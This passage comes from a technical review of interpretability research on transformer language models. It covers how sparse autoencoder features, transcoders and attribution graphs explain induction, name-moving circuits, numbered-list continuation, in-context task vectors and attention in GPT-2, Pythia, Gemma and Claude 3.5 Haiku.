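The scores for whole heads were mostly noise, and heads known to work together did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues found a clear signal when they scored the parts of each head separately. In each S-inhibition head, one or two parts had a much stronger connection to name mover 9.9 than the rest. In head 8.6, one part scored five standard deviations above the average.

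They then tested how these parts affect the model's behaviour by measuring head 9.9's attention to the answer minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name. Deleting the highest-scoring part of a single S-inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14%, although deleting the one in head 7.3 had little effect.

A second experiment replaced the output of an S-inhibition head with a multiple of the direction that its strongest part writes to. Multiples of one sign made head 9.9 attend less to the first name, and multiples of the other sign made it attend less to the second, regardless of which name was repeated. The vector came from the weights and contained no information about the sentence. Random heads and other parts did not have this effect. An S-inhibition head's signal can therefore be as simple as one number that selects the first or second name.

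This may be consistent with the finding about "and", because the two studies intervened at different points. Kissane and colleagues patched the signal at the second "John", before the S-inhibition heads read it, while Merullo and colleagues changed what those heads write. The model could use "and" to work out which name is repeated and then pass on only "first" or "second". The sentences in *Talking Heads* all join the names with "and", so they can't settle whether the findings conflict. *Talking Heads* also found that a three-dimensional part of GPT-2's activations indexes items in longer lists by position, which makes it more plausible that a general representation of first and second contributes to the unexplained 43%.

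Franco and Crovella (2024) also used singular vectors in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. They found that the signals between GPT-2 small's attention heads often involve only a few of these vectors, which makes it easier to separate a signal from the rest of the residual stream. They used this sparsity to trace parts of the indirect-object circuit and described its redundant paths in more detail than earlier studies had.

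So SAEs were not necessary to isolate or control the positional signal. The weight-based work did start with an advantage, because Merullo and colleagues looked at pairs of heads that Wang and colleagues had already connected. The idea that "and" matters came from reading the texts on which three SAE features were active. In principle, one could read the texts that activate a singular vector in the same way. Changing a word and patching the activations is then enough to test the idea. Features were a quick way to find a good hypothesis here, but there is little reason to think they were the only way.

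### Where the dictionaries fail

Kissane and colleagues also checked whether their SAEs preserve the information needed for the task. They replaced the output of each attention layer with its SAE reconstruction, one layer at a time. The logit difference stayed roughly the same for layers 1 to 6 but fell noticeably for layers 0, 7 and 8.

It rose for layers 9 to 11, but the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary also changed a lot, so the reconstructions were probably damaging something. The researchers suspect that the SAEs lack features for the negative name movers, which normally lower the logit of the answer, but they did not investigate this further.

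The SAEs therefore work in the layers with the "and" features but fail in the layers with the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, so Kissane and colleagues could not build a complete feature circuit. They avoided this problem when analyzing the path through head 8.6 by combining features from layer 5 with the head's actual weights. They suggest that the middle layers use general features, such as "this word is a repeat", while the late layers need a separate feature for each name. Any one name is rare in the training text, so an SAE has few chances to learn its feature.

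Ge and colleagues traced paths all the way from the words to the prediction, but only for two sentences and with the error terms left out. Their dictionaries also miss much of the variance. The SAEs for the attention outputs explain 69% of it in layer 3 and 75% in layer 4, and the transcoders for layers 4 to 8 explain 73 to 74%. Wang and colleagues had tested their circuit of attention heads for faithfulness and completeness, but none of the studies in this group ran those tests on a full feature circuit.

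The experiments on "and" also cover only GPT-2 small, which has about 100 million parameters. Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on models of up to two billion parameters, but did not repeat the indirect-object analysis on the larger ones. Merullo and colleagues included Pythia-160M, which is not much larger than GPT-2 small. A larger model might well track who is who in a sentence without relying so heavily on "and".

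## Copying and continuing patterns in context, 2024 to 2025

In the indirect-object circuit, induction heads signal that a name has come up before. More often, when a token repeats, they copy whatever followed it last time. Head-level analysis had already explained this copying in detail, so features were unlikely to reveal a new basic mechanism. Features were more useful for telling similar heads apart and for studying patterns that a model continues without literally copying, such as numbered lists and tasks taught by examples.

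### One copied letter

Ge and colleagues traced the copying of a single letter in GPT-2 small. Their text was "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM", in which "WebM" is two tokens, "Web" and "M". At the second "Web", a feature in the attention output activates and raises the logit of "M". They call it a capital induction feature because it promotes single capital letters.

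They first held the attention weights fixed and worked out which earlier features contribute to this activity through OV circuits. Most of it comes from features at the first "M". One feature in the first MLP, which responds to "M", supplies 35.0%. Seven others supply another 33.0%, and each marks the token as either "M" or a single capital letter. Most of these contributions pass through head 5.1.

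To find out why head 5.1 attends to the first "M", they then divided its attention score among pairs of features, a method the next section covers. The pairs that contribute most combine a "Web" feature at the second "Web" with a "preceded by Web" feature at the first "M". The "preceded by Web" feature gets its information mainly through head 2.2, which attends one token back with the help of features in the first attention layer that collect information about position.

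Nearly all of this restates the induction mechanism described in 2021. Head 2.2 is the previous-token head, as Wang and colleagues had already identified. The induction head's QK circuit matches "Web" with "preceded by Web", and its OV circuit copies the "M" features.

Part of the copied content is a category, "single capital letter", rather than a particular token, and this detail does go beyond the older account. A feature writes to the same direction whenever it is active, so if the capital induction feature promotes capital letters in general, it cannot by itself make the model prefer "M" to "K". Other features would have to do that, and Ge and colleagues do not identify them. They also studied only this one sentence and did not intervene on the features, though the basic mechanism hardly needs more confirmation.

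### A feature for one word

Kissane and colleagues studied one induction feature in GELU-2L, a two-layer model made for interpretability research. The feature is active on "black" when "blackboard" appeared earlier in the text. They proposed that it responds to the second X in any text of the form "X board … X", and they tested this label with unusual care.

The label is specific if the feature is active only on this pattern. To check, the researchers wrote a simple rule that finds the pattern in text and compared its matches with the feature's activity. Strong activity clearly coincided with the pattern, but weak activity often occurred elsewhere. In some of those cases, the text contained a looser version of the pattern that the rule had missed. Others may occur because the dictionary is small, with about 16,000 features for a model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A concept that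 lacks its own feature may show up as weak activity in several unrelated ones.

The label is sensitive if the feature is active whenever the pattern occurs. The researchers applied the rule to a million tokens and found 68 places where the pattern was present but the feature was off. They read all 68 and judged that "board" was clearly not the word to predict there, often because another token was a stronger candidate for copying. One was program code in which "on" was followed once by "Board" and later by "Challenge" and "Offer". They do not say how often the pattern occurred in total, so the 68 misses can't be turned into a rate. But these cases do refine the label, because the feature seems to track whether induction favours "board", not just whether the pattern is present.

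They also tested two other labels for the feature. In a repeated sequence of random tokens, it was active only where "board" came next, so it is not a general signal for induction. It also does not mark every place where the model expects "board". It was inactive on "In the classroom, the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", but became active when an earlier part of the sentence mentioned a chalkboard.

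The feature's causes and effects also fit its label. Head 1.6, an induction head, accounts for 94% of the variance in the feature's activity, and when that activity is high, nearly all of it comes from earlier "board" tokens. Ablating the feature over 10 million tokens made the model's predictions worse, and 82% of the decline occurred where "board" was the correct next token.

Kissane and colleagues found 586 features to which head 1.6 was by far the main contributor, and tested whether they were induction features too. For each feature, they sampled 200 texts containing the token that the feature promotes most. An induction feature should be inactive just before the token first appears and active when the same pair of tokens comes up again. Of the 586 features, 450 behaved this way more than 60% of the time, compared with 3 of 500 features to which head 1.6 contributed little.

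The head-level account describes all of this with one rule, which works for any pair of tokens. The dictionary splits that rule into separate features for "board" and hundreds of other words, but the same head produces them all, so they do not show that the model has hundreds of copying mechanisms. "Board is next" is better seen as one value of a single variable, the token that induction predicts. A feature circuit for one sentence would show only that value and would leave out the most informative fact about induction, its generality. A dictionary with one such feature for every token in the vocabulary would also need about 50,000 features for induction alone.

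### Long and short matches

Kissane and colleagues compared two induction heads in the same layer of GPT-2 small, 5.1 and 5.5, to find out why the model has several. They examined the ten features each head contributes to most. Head 5.1's features tended to be active only when at least two tokens in a row matched, as in "A B C … A B", where the model should predict "C". This suggested that 5.1 requires a longer match, while a single repeated token is enough for 5.5.

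They then tested the idea without the dictionary by measuring each head's induction score, the average attention it pays to the token that induction would copy. The test sequences were random tokens with a repeated stretch of varying length. Head 5.1 scored below 0.3 when one token matched and rose to over 0.7 for longer matches, while head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 with one matching token.

In a second test, they found long matches in ordinary text and replaced "A" with a random token, so that only "B" still matched. The induction score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, so it almost stopped doing induction, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

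Two more measurements were consistent with this finding. As the match gets longer, head 5.1's direct contribution to the right token's logit rises sharply, while head 5.5's stays roughly constant. In a random sample of text, where each head attended strongly to some token, 5.1 was mostly completing long matches and 5.5 mostly short ones.

This finding adds a division of labour to the head-level account, and experiments on ordinary attention weights confirm it. Features deserve slightly less credit than that suggests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already found long-match induction in 2023, in both induction heads of a two-layer model without MLPs, so only the specialisation was new. Anyone who had thought to vary the length of the match could also have found the difference in 2022. As with the word "and" in the indirect-object task, the hypothesis came from the features, and simpler methods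 were enough to test it.

The division would explain why Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect objects includes head 5.5 but not 5.1. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first "John" follows "and" and the second follows a comma, so only one token matches, which is too short a match for head 5.1.

It also fits the "WebM" sentence, where the copying went through head 5.1 and the text repeats two tokens, "in Web", before the "M". But the feature pairs that Ge and colleagues describe don't fully explain that head's attention. They compare "Web" with "preceded by Web", which is a match of one token. If the head compared nothing else, changing the token before it would make no difference, but in the experiment on ordinary text it made almost all the difference. The head must therefore also have information about the earlier token, "in", which could come from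 a feature for "preceded by in Web" or from many weaker pairs that add up. Neither study traced this second comparison.

### How many jobs a head has

The same kind of inspection produced the estimate, mentioned earlier, that about 90% of GPT-2 small's heads are polysemantic. The method relies on a detail of how Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs. They joined the outputs of all twelve heads in a layer end to end and trained one SAE on the result. Each feature's direction therefore consists of twelve slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes:

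share of head k in feature i = ‖slice k of vᵢ‖ / Σⱼ ‖slice j of vᵢ‖

For example, if one slice has length 0.6 and the other eleven have length 0.1 each, the first head's share is 0.6 / 1.7, or about 35%. The researchers used these shares to pick each head's ten features, and the results fall into four groups:

| The head's ten features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All closely related | 14 | 9.7% |
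| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.5% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.7% |
| More varied | 118 | 81.9% |

The 90% figure counts every head outside the first row. If one forgives the exceptions in the second row, it falls to about 85%.

Ten features per head is a small sample, so the estimate could be too high or too low. If a head's main function produces most of its strongest features, features from its other functions might not reach the top ten. For this reason, Kissane and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound. They also note that the method misses functions that several heads share. In GELU-2L, for instance, three heads each contribute noticeably to a feature that is active in questions beginning with "Which".

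But the count also depends on how broadly one defines a job, and a broader definition would lower it. All ten features of head 5.10 track the topic of a text and promote words related to it. The annotator classed the head as polysemantic because the topics have little to do with each other, though the researchers concede that one could call it a general "context" head. By the same strict standard, an induction head would have a separate job for every word it can copy. No level of description is obviously correct. The researchers confirmed two jobs without using features for only one head, 10.2. It seems safe to say that many heads do several things, but the 90% figure should not be treated as a measurement.

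### From "3" to "4"

Continuing a numbered list requires more than copying. After "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter", an induction head would attend to "3", the token that followed "Chapter" last time, but the correct next token is "4".

Marks and colleagues found this behaviour without looking for it. They collected texts on which Pythia-70M confidently predicts the correct next token. They left out those in which the last token and the right answer had already occurred side by side, because plain induction would solve them. They then grouped the remaining texts by similarity in either the model's internal activity or its gradients, and computed a feature circuit for each of thousands of groups, one of which consisted of number sequences.

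These texts have no paired sentence to supply replacement values, so the researchers estimated how much setting each feature to zero would worsen the model's prediction of the right token. They added up each feature's effects over all positions, so the circuit does not show where in the text a feature acts.

The early features in the number-sequence circuit respond to particular tokens, such as "3". Slightly later features respond to the number in several forms, including "iii" and "Three". Two kinds of features then together feed more specific features in layer 5. General successor features in the attention output of layer 3 promote the next item after many different numbers and letters. Narrow induction features respond to a pattern like "A3 … A" and carry forward information about the "3". The most active of the specific features in layer 5 promotes "4" when the list has reached 3 and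 every item begins with the same words.

Researchers had already described both induction and succession at the level of attention heads. In 2023, Gould and colleagues found successor heads, which promote the next item in a sequence. The new claim from the feature circuit is that the model combines the two mechanisms, so that induction finds the last item in the list and succession advances it to the next. If true, this division of roles is new, at least for this task.

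The evidence for this is thin, however. It consists of estimated effects and labels that the researchers wrote themselves, and they describe evaluating such automatically discovered circuits as an open problem. One test could be to change the last "Chapter" in the text to "Section". The words would no longer match, so the narrow induction features should switch off while the general successor features stay active, and the probability of "4" should fall, but not to zero. Replacing one attention head at a time would show whether the two contributions come from different heads. The circuit cannot show this because its attention features cover whole layers.

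Kissane and colleagues found similar successor features in GPT-2 small. One in layer 9 is active when "16" has appeared earlier in a sequence and promotes "17". These features depend heavily on head 9.1, the same head that carries the start year to the last position in the greater-than task. The head may be doing the same thing in both tasks, since attending to a number and promoting the numbers after it would be useful for each.

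### Tasks taught by examples

Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a language model can answer "slow", although that word is not in the prompt. The model has to infer from the examples that the task is to give the opposite, and induction heads alone do not explain how it does this.

Two groups, Hendel and colleagues in 2023 and Todd and colleagues soon after, found that the model stores the task as a direction in the residual stream. One takes many prompts for the same task and averages the vector at the arrow in one of the middle layers:

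v(task) = average of x at "→" over many prompts for the task

Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one prompt. One then adds the result to the vector at the arrow in a prompt that has no examples:

new x at "→" = x + v(task)

If the task is opposites and the prompt is just "fast →", the model now tends to predict "slow". Hendel and colleagues called the vector that causes this a task vector, and Todd and colleagues called it a function vector. The experiment shows that the vector is enough to make the model do the task, but not how the model builds the vector from the examples or what the vector is made of.

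Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) studied both questions in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*. They used Gemma 2B, the 18-layer model in which Ferrando and Costa-jussà had found the agreement head 13.7. Their 23 tasks included opposites, translation, verb tenses, plurals and country capitals.

Researchers first tried to write the task vectors at layer 12 as sums of SAE features. Passing a vector through the SAE gave more than ten active features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstruction worked noticeably less well than the original vector. Part of the problem is that the SAE was trained on activations at single positions, while a task vector is an average over many prompts and does not resemble any of the individual activations.

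So they let the task itself select the features. They started from the SAE's own weights θ for the vector and adjusted them to make this loss small:

v(θ) = Σᵢ θᵢ vᵢ + b

loss = (prediction error on prompts without examples, with v(θ) added at the arrow) + λ‖θ‖₁

The second term pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Across several models and dictionaries, this procedure removed 50 to 80% of the active features while roughly preserving the vector's effect, and sometimes increasing it. This means the procedure selects features that can produce the task, but the model might normally rely on others.

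Many of the remaining features were easy to interpret. Kharlapenko and colleagues call them task-execution features, and in ordinary text they are most active just before the task is completed. One for opposites is active on "and" in phrases like "hot and cold". One for translation into English is active on the opening bracket in "joie de vivre (joy of life)". In prompts with examples, 89.8% of the execution features' total activity is on the arrows.

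To see what a single feature does, the researchers added it at the arrow in prompts without examples and measured how much the prediction error fell on each task. Most features helped with one task or a few related ones. Some translation tasks shared a general feature, which suggests that the model represents "translate" separately from the language. The published chart makes the features look more selective than the raw data, because the researchers rescaled the results for each task, set small values to zero and left out weak features. An unfiltered chart in the appendix still shows a few features that strongly promote their own task, and many with weaker and less specific effects.

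In the reverse experiment, the researchers subtracted the same features at the arrows of prompts that did contain examples. Accuracy fell, but the effects were much less selective. Subtracting features with no clear link to a task could also substantially reduce accuracy on it. The evidence that an execution feature can start its task is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that the model specifically needs that feature.

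### How the model recognises the task

To find out where the information in the execution features comes from, Kharlapenko and colleagues adapted the circuit method that Marks and colleagues had used for agreement. Prompts with examples repeat the same structure, so the researchers treated a feature's effects on all the arrows as one node, its effects on all the answers as another, and so on.

They also measured the prediction error on every example after the first. When they scored only the final answer, relevant features often appeared to harm predictions on the earlier examples, possibly because copying matters more for the last one. Scoring the earlier examples too gives the task features more weight relative to the copying features that such a repetitive prompt also activates. This is reasonable for studying the task features, but the resulting circuit is a poor guide to how much of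 the model's success comes from copying.

The circuits contained a second group, which the researchers call task-detection features. These are active after a task has been completed, and in prompts with examples, 96.8% of their activity is on the answers. For instance, the detection feature for opposites responds to the second half of pairs such as "defensive positions and offensive positions". Adding a detection feature at the answer of a made-up example also improved the model's performance, most of all in layers 10 and 11, just before the layer with the execution features.

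On this account, each answer in the prompt activates a detection feature, and attention carries this information to the next arrow, where it activates an execution feature, partly through MLPs. To test this, the researchers ablated the strongest detection feature for each task while holding the attention weights fixed, and measured the activity of the execution features. For most tasks, the matching execution feature became much less active. Among the translation tasks, ablating one task's detection feature also affected the other tasks' execution features. Because attention was fixed, the experiment shows that the information passes through OV circuits, but it did not test whether detection features also help heads attend to the answers.

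The link was unusually weak when the task was to name a person's profession or to turn a verb into its "-ing" form. The profession result may be weak because, for some tasks, the researchers found several narrow detection features, such as one for journalism, instead of a single general one. Ablating a feature for one profession would do little when the answers in the prompt name many different ones. The researchers attribute the narrow features to the limited capacity of their SAEs. The model may also have no separate signal that the task is to name a profession, and may represent only what kind of word each answer is.

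That second reading applies beyond professions. The detection feature for countries is active on names like "Bulgaria" and "Ireland" in ordinary news text, where there is no task to detect, so "country" would be a plainer label for it. Information that the earlier answers were all countries is useful, but it doesn't distinguish naming the country a city is in from naming the country a person comes from. Opposites support the researchers' label better, because no word is an opposite on its own and the feature has to respond to a relation between two words. A direct test would mix prompts that have the same kind of answer but require different relations, and check whether the detection features respond differently to them.

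### What the circuits cover

Circuits of 500 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.6 across the tasks. When Kharlapenko and colleagues restricted the ablations to layers 11 and 12, 10 to 60 nodes were enough for the same score. These figures are not directly comparable with those for agreement in Pythia and Gemma-2-2B, because Kharlapenko and colleagues set features to zero instead of to their average.

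Their search also began at layer 10, leaving more than half of the model intact. It therefore didn't examine whatever the earlier layers do to work out the relation between "hot" and "cold". The researchers excluded those layers partly because the layers deal mostly with individual words, and partly because the estimated effects there agreed poorly with the exact ones. For attention and MLP features, the estimates became adequate only in the last third of the model, which is a reason for caution about the connections between detection and execution.

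The circuits were fairly specific to their tasks. The researchers ablated the most important nodes for one task until its faithfulness fell to 0.3, then tested all the other tasks. Most were little affected, except closely related ones such as the different translation tasks. But the researchers had to ablate several hundred features to damage a task at all, far more than in the agreement circuits, and they often saw several detection or execution features competing for the same role. The mechanism is therefore more redundant than one feature detecting a task and another executing it.

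### Beyond the task vector

The task vector had already shown that the model represents the task at the arrow, and averaged activations confirm this without a dictionary, so features mostly added detail about what that representation contains. The more interesting finding is that the task vector's components are also active in everyday prose. This suggests that the model handles "fast →" partly with whatever it uses to anticipate "cold" in "hot and cold", and does not need a mechanism specific to prompts with examples. One could test this without features by averaging the vectors at "and" in many such phrases and adding the result at the arrow after "fast". If the model then predicts "slow", the two situations share a representation.

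The detection step adds to the task-vector account, which did not explain how the vector forms, but it is less clearly new to the field. *Label Words Are Anchors*, a 2023 paper on four text classification datasets, found that information collects at the answers in a prompt and that the model later uses it for its prediction. Kharlapenko and colleagues describe those results as similar to their own, in different terminology. The earlier paper supports part of the feature-level account because it found the same route from the answers to the prediction without SAEs. Only the feature-level account identifies which property of the answers the model passes on, and the evidence for that comes from the SAE dictionary at both ends of the connection.

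The account also depends on the model identifying a task it learned in training. All 23 tasks are of this kind, with short answers that follow a simple rule. If a prompt used an invented rule, such as a mapping between made-up words, the dictionary would probably not contain an execution feature for it, and the model would have to derive the rule from the examples in some other way.

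## Why heads attend where they do, 2024 to 2026

Many feature-circuit analyses, including those of Ge and colleagues and Dunefsky and colleagues, hold the model's attention weights fixed, so they show what a head copied but not why it attended where it did. This was often the part that head-level accounts explained best. The 2021 account of induction mostly explains how a head finds the right token, and the S-inhibition heads matter because they change where the name mover heads attend.

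### What attribution graphs leave out

The problem is easiest to see in Anthropic's work on larger models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. These graphs trace one prediction on one prompt back through features. They trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When the largest transcoder replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that were very easy for the model to predict.

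To study a prompt, the researchers add the error terms back in and fix the attention weights and the rescaling before each layer at their recorded values. The result matches the original model's output exactly on that prompt. The input to each feature is a weighted sum over earlier features, as in the graphs of Ge and colleagues, but it also includes tokens and error terms. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%.

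The exact match is weak evidence about mechanism, because the error terms guarantee it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later and much worse for effects many layers later.

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph doesn't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows "Sally" features at the earlier "Sally" promoting "Sally" at the end, but it doesn't show that the model found the name by matching "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues concede that this could be seen as a regression from earlier work. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the "B" in the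 question but doesn't show how the model identified 1945, the option labelled "B", as correct.

When Haiku completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", "National" has very little influence in the attribution graph. The researchers suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where heads attend. So a missing connection in an attribution graph is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

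The graphs also show only active features, so they leave out any feature that others have suppressed. In the bracket example, the in-bracket feature would disappear from the graph once closing brackets suppressed it, although its absence might be what matters. Researchers can add such features by hand, but they first have to guess which ones.

Fixed attention remains common. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to image generators, also uses the attention probabilities recorded on the input under study.

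### A sum over pairs of features

A head's attention weights come from scores. The score that position i gives to position j is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two residual-stream vectors separately:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

W_QK is the matrix of the head's QK circuit, with a constant scaling factor included. If an SAE rewrites both vectors as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

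score(i, j) = Σₐ Σ_b fₐ(xᵢ) · f_b(xⱼ) · (vₐᵀ W_QK v_b) + terms involving offsets and errors

Feature a is on the query side, at the position that attends, and feature b is on the key side, at the position that may receive attention. In an invented example, an "Aunt" feature has activity 2 at the second "Aunt", and a "previous word was Aunt" feature has activity 1.5 at "Sally". If the weight for this pair is 0.8, the pair adds 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the attention score.

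With 100 active features at each position, 10,000 feature pairs can contribute to a single attention score of one head. As with the name movers, only differences between scores matter, so a pair that adds 2.4 to the score at every position does not affect where the head attends. Many models, including Pythia, Gemma and Llama, also rotate queries and keys according to their positions, so the weight for a pair depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

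Ge and colleagues had used this decomposition for the "Web" example in 2024, and Kissane and colleagues had used it for one path in the indirect-object circuit. Both groups applied it to a few heads whose roles were fairly clear, but a method for new behaviours also has to find the relevant heads.

### Tracing attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, worked out how much each head contributes to each connection in a graph. This is hard when the two features are many layers apart, because information can pass through a chain of heads. With ten heads per layer, there are 100,000 ways to pass through one head in each of five layers. They therefore trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and connected only features in adjacent layers, so that no connection passes through more than one head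 in a row. The contribution of head h to the connection from an earlier feature s to a later feature t is then

loading of h = aₛ · aₜ · (vₜᵀ OVₕ vₛ) · Aₕ

where aₛ and aₜ are the features' activities, vₛ and vₜ are their directions, and Aₕ is the attention that the head pays from t's position to s's. The heads with the largest loadings are the ones whose scores are worth splitting into pairs. But this choice gives up the main advantage of transcoders, since connections through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question.

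When "Aunt" appears again after "Aunt Sally", a small set of heads carries "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Pairs of features suggest that these heads attend to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. They can identify "Sally" as an aunt's name because other heads have already copied information to it from the first "Aunt". Those other heads attend from "Sally" to the first "Aunt" mainly because "first name" features on the query side match "title before a name" features on the key side.

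To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only from the QK circuits of selected heads, roughly 3 to 10% of the total. Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get this effect. Other heads had presumably been compensating, like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small.

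The steps are the same as in the 2021 account of induction, but at the feature level, the match seems to depend partly on a category. In "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary", the model also matches the word itself, because "Mary" features on the query side interact with "token after Mary" features on the key side. The two kinds of match contribute separately to the attention score. Olsson and colleagues had already found induction heads that match on meaning, but this example shows what such a match might consist of.

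The intervention confirms that the features act through attention, but it uses the same dictionary that the explanation came from. The explanation also leaves out position, a serious omission for a head that normally attends one token back. One test would be to put a nickname between "Aunt" and "Sally". If "title before a name" matters more than position, the head should still attend to "Aunt". Adding "Uncle Bob" to the text would test the other step, because a feature for both aunts and uncles cannot explain why the model would predict "Sally" over "Bob".

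The method also partly explained how Haiku produces opposites. When Haiku completes a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit", inhibiting the "opposite" features on the query side makes it predict "petit" or synonyms such as "faible". *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar step in a model with sparser attention, in which a few heads turn features for "large" into features for "small" as they copy them.

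Kamath and colleagues found that when Haiku answers yes-or-no questions such as whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and others do so if they clash. They found no clear evidence that Haiku works out the banana's colour and compares it with "yellow". Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries shifted attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also responded to sums, both correct (such as 18 + 5 = 23) and incorrect.

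This is a better candidate for a new mechanism than the induction example, and some of the evidence for it does not depend on features. The eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive for heads that detect a fit and negative for heads that detect a clash, and scaling the output of even one such head can reverse the answer. A graph with fixed attention would not have shown the difference between the two cases, because "banana" features feed the later steps in both and only the heads that carry them differ.

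Kamath and colleagues still lack an automatic way to explain why a head did not attend somewhere else, which matters because positions compete for attention. In the multiple-choice circuit, they found that heads attend to "correct answer" features, but errors in the dictionary hid part of the circuit, so they could not fully trace how the model decides which answer is correct.

### Features that steer attention

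The weight for a pair of features depends on the model and the dictionary, so one can calculate it without running any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, did this for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For every head, they calculated how each feature from the layer below would divide its attention if every feature in the dictionary were available as a key:

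share(a → b) = exp(score(a, b)) / Σ_c exp(score(a, c))

A query specialist is a feature for which, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention goes to ten features. A key hub is a feature that receives, on average, more than 25% of the attention of the ten features that attend to it most. Both kinds occurred at every depth of all three models.

They then removed these features on real text and compared each removal with that of another feature of similar size, active at the same position in the same text. Removing a query specialist changed the relevant head's attention more than removing the other feature in 93 to 100% of pairs, by a median factor of 43 to 2,161 depending on the layer and model. Removing a key hub had the larger effect in 88 to 98% of pairs, by a median factor of 9 to 37.

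These results are good evidence that features that steer attention can be identified from the weights. The very large factors are less impressive than they look, because Liu and Deng selected the specialist for the same head they measured. An ordinary feature of the same size would probably have little effect on that head. The calculation also leaves out the rotation by position. The test measures attention rather than the model's predictions, so it does not show what the steering is for.

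In Gemma, features that promote a recognisable group of words tended to have weaker attention scores than other features, though the two groups overlap a lot. Some features that direct attention may therefore look meaningless to an analyst who labels features only by the words they promote. Reading the weights doesn't require a contrast between singular and plural sentences, so in studies of agreement it could find the purely structural features that the method of Marks and colleagues would miss.

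### A dictionary no better than random directions

Solinsky and Pakhomov trained a dictionary on the queries and keys themselves in Pythia-70M, hoping to find a feature that marks a noun as the subject of a verb. They chose head 5 in layer 5, which carries 56% of the influence of a "plural noun" feature at the subject on a "plural verb" feature at the last token. Their dictionary for this head had 1,024 features. They ablated each one in turn from the query at the last token and measured how much of that influence remained.

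Ablating each of 113 features (11.04%) weakened the link by more than half, but 119 of 1,024 random directions (11.62%) had the same effect. The test therefore did not single out agreement features. The researchers concluded that the dictionary was useless for explaining attention and abandoned it, although their dictionaries for the vectors that heads copy did contain useful features.

The dictionary had reconstructed queries and keys unusually well, so accurate reconstruction is not enough. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that queries and keys contain too little information for such a large dictionary. The test may also be part of the problem. If a position receives only a small share of attention, lowering its score by 0.7 relative to the others is enough to halve that share. When one in nine random directions can break a link, many irrelevant features will look important.

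The experiment covers one link in one small model, and it does not refute the work on Haiku, which passed residual-stream features through the QK circuit. But it shows why studies of attention need random or matched controls, because without a control, 113 features would have seemed to matter.

Other researchers look for the relevant directions without an ordinary SAE. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* finds small subspaces in which queries and keys align, including some for categories of words. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* extends Franco and Crovella's approach and uses a single run of the model to extract the signals that cause a head to attend. Researchers have also replaced attention layers with many small units, few of which are active at once. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank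 Sparse Decomposition* (2025) did this in a two-layer model and recovered the induction circuit, but the model was too limited to show much else. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, now offers graphs with such units for Qwen3-1.7B, a larger open model.

### From connections to a whole prediction

A graph can contain sensible features and still fail to explain why the model made its prediction. On the online forum LessWrong, a contributor named David describes a project that applied the method of Marks and colleagues to GPT-2 small. The aim was to explain whole predictions on ordinary prompts well enough to write them out as an algorithm. The team estimated each feature's importance as its activity times the slope of the prediction error, then looked at the most important feature for each of five prompts:

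| Prompt | Most likely next token | Probability | What the top feature promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ) | 82% | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | Jordan | 81% | Surnames of various Michaels |
| Make America Great | Again | 95% | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | question | 6% | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | hello | 9% | Code |

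David counts two of the five, the parenthesis and "question", as matching the model's top prediction, though the feature for surnames comes close. The earlier parts of those two graphs did not help explain the predictions. For each graph, the team looked at the strongest connection from each of three earlier parts of the model. Two of the three features were the same in both graphs, one with no clear meaning and one that promoted casual exclamations. Shared features can hardly explain why the model predicts a closing parenthesis in one case and "question" in the other.

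David concludes that single-layer dictionaries are not enough and that cross-layer transcoders probably are, citing Anthropic's account of how Haiku adds two-digit numbers. The project does not establish that the type of dictionary was the cause, because the Anthropic work also used a different model, task and method. Another likely cause is that the project had no comparison sentence like those in the agreement study. With a single prompt, a feature that helps predict almost any next word can rank near the top. Cross-layer transcoders would not explain the attention patterns either, and Ameisen and colleagues describe even their successful circuits as partial accounts.

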